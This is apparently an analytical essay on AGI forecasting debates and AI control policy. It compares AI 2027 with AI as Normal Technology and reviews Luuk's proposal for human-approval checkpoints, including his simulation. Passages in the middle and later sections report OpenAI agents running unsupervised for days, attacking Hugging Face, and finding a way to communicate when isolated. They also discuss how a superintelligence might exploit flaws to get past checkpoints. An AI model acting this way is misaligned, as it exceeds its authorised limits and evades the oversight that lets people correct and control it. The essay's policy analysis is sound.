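In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon become superintelligent. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, which predicts gradual change, came out the same month. At a workshop that July, members of both groups looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find hardly any. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) then listed eleven points of agreement. It defines "strong AGI" as systems that can learn, adapt, work autonomously and cooperate at least as well as the best people, and do virtually everything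 faster and more cheaply.

| Subject | What both groups accept | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival of strong AGI | It probably won't arrive before 2029 | The median dates of three *AI 2027* authors are 2030, 2033 and 2035; Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect it soon |
| Effect of strong AGI | If it arrives within ten years, life will not be normal | Narayanan and Kapoor think that building it would require slow feedback from the real world |
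| Test scores | AI may beat experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028 | Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to remain better at many jobs for at least 50 years |
| Everyday tasks | AI may still be unreliable at booking a flight in 2029 | The *AI 2027* authors expect a solution within about ten years, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to take much longer |
| Alignment | Nobody has solved it, so other safeguards are necessary | The *AI 2027* authors expect those safeguards to fail against superhuman systems |

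Both groups want developers to be open about their safety measures, independent auditors to check models during and after training, and the law to protect employees who report dangers. They want governments to hire enough experts to follow what AI companies are doing. They would not let current AI control critical systems such as nuclear weapons or data centres. They agree that rapid improvement through automated AI research would be dangerous if a company kept it secret, though Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such research would lead to superintelligence.

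The decision rule helps explain why the two groups can agree on so much. Suppose one group puts $p$ at 10 per cent and the other at 80. In the invented example, both would support incident reporting and better security and reject warning labels, but they would disagree about a pause. The joint statement similarly leaves out a general pause and a ban on open-weight models. In AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the *AI 2027* side criticises the other for setting aside "speculative" risks and for failing to prepare for risks that aren't immediate. That disagreement is mostly about policies whose break-even probability lies between the two groups' estimates.

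The two opposing groups both expected that, before strong AGI, AI would mostly be a tool that couldn't work autonomously for long periods, but their agreement doesn't make the forecast correct. Eight months later, OpenAI's agents worked for days without supervision and attacked Hugging Face. The incident strengthens the case for the policies the groups share, but it also suggests that both may have underestimated how soon agents would make those policies necessary. The groups plan to develop measurements that would show early which of the two futures they predict is approaching.

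In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) look for agreement on aims. They argue that people can benefit from AI only if they keep meaningful control over their lives and rival powers remain stable enough to make that possible. Few people would object to these aims, but a legislator would still need to work out which laws serve them.

### Limiting what systems may do and know

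Luuk proposes a policy that would apply to AI of any ability. In his formula, intelligence has no effect without control, so he wants governments to limit systems' control and access to knowledge before they try to limit intelligence.

Under his proposal, an AI system would give advice by default and would need explicit approval to act. Regulators would audit what a system connected to essential services can do, and at least two people would have to approve its most important actions. For example, software at a waterworks could recommend a new dose of chlorine, but two engineers would have to turn physical keys before the dose changed. This would protect equally well against a programming error, a hacker or a misaligned agent, so the case for it hardly depends on $p$.

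Luuk tested the idea by adding checkpoints to his simulation of agents making discoveries. In the digital version, ten important steps took 20 times as long as the others, as if the agent had to wait for permission.

| Agent | Time without checkpoints | Time with checkpoints | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.3 | 146 | 1.6 times |
| Highly intelligent | 10.5 | 51.5 | 4.9 times |

He concludes that checkpoints hold back the intelligent agent disproportionately, because it wastes little time on bad ideas and so spends a much larger share of its time waiting. That is true proportionally, but in absolute terms the checkpoints delayed the intelligent agent less, by 41 units of time compared with about 56 for the ordinary one, and the intelligent agent still finished far ahead.

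The same figures don't show that limiting control works better than limiting intelligence. Replacing the intelligent agent with the ordinary one made the work take 8.6 times as long, a greater slowdown than the checkpoints caused. Luuk acknowledges that lower intelligence delayed progress in every scenario, but he doubts that limiting it is practical. He argues that people won't be able to reduce a system's intelligence in time if it is improving very fast, and that limits on control will also work if it is improving slowly. He adds that developers would resist limiting intelligence because it makes systems less useful. These arguments are reasonable, but the simulation doesn't test them.

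The simulation also assumes that no agent can get round a checkpoint. But when OpenAI tried to isolate its agents, they found a way to communicate. Luuk accepts that if every complex system had a flaw that a superintelligence could exploit, limits on control would eventually fail and only alignment would protect people. He replies that an agent would have to find the flaw, get access to it and act before anyone responded, and that each step depends on how well people have designed the system. His proposal is weakest for purely digital actions, such as transferring money, which an agent could complete before anyone noticed.

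Limits on knowledge are harder to apply. A developer could remove information about weapons from the training data, but Karnofsky notes that finding all of it is difficult and that removing it might make the model worse at ordinary chemistry. An agent with internet access might also look up what its developer removed.

Approvals slow down work, so companies have a reason to weaken them. They also take up attention. An employee who spent one minute on each of 500 daily requests would need more than eight hours, and would probably start approving them without reading them. A company can avoid this by letting agents take minor, reversible actions on their own and saving human approval for the few that could do serious damage.
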